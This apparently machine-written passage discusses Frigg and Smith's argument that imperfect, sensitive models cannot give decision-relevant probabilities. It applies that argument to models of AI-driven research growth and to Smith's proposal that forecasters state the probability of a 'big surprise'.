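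In *An Ineffective Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith replied that critics had misread their argument. The two had argued that models are limited in their ability to give decision-relevant probabilities when they are both imperfect and sensitive to small changes in their equations. One of their main targets was a set of British projections from 2009, which gave probabilities of local climate change for squares 25 km wide, up to the 2080s. Such detailed probabilities can be wrong even when the global average is robust.

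The argument from averages is weaker for AI. The fish population stays between zero and its maximum, which limits how far its average can drift, but effective compute and research speed have no such limit within the range that matters. Models of AI-driven research can also go badly wrong without being chaotic, because a small change in the exponent p can turn steady growth into explosive growth.

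Smith has suggested that forecasters publish, alongside their model's results, the probability of a "big surprise", meaning an outcome that the model cannot represent. If a model gives a 90% chance that a milestone will arrive by 2030, and its builder thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is badly wrong, the builder can conclude only that the chance of the milestone arriving by then is between 72% and 92%. The builder has to defend the 20% by judgement, because running the model more times cannot produce that figure.
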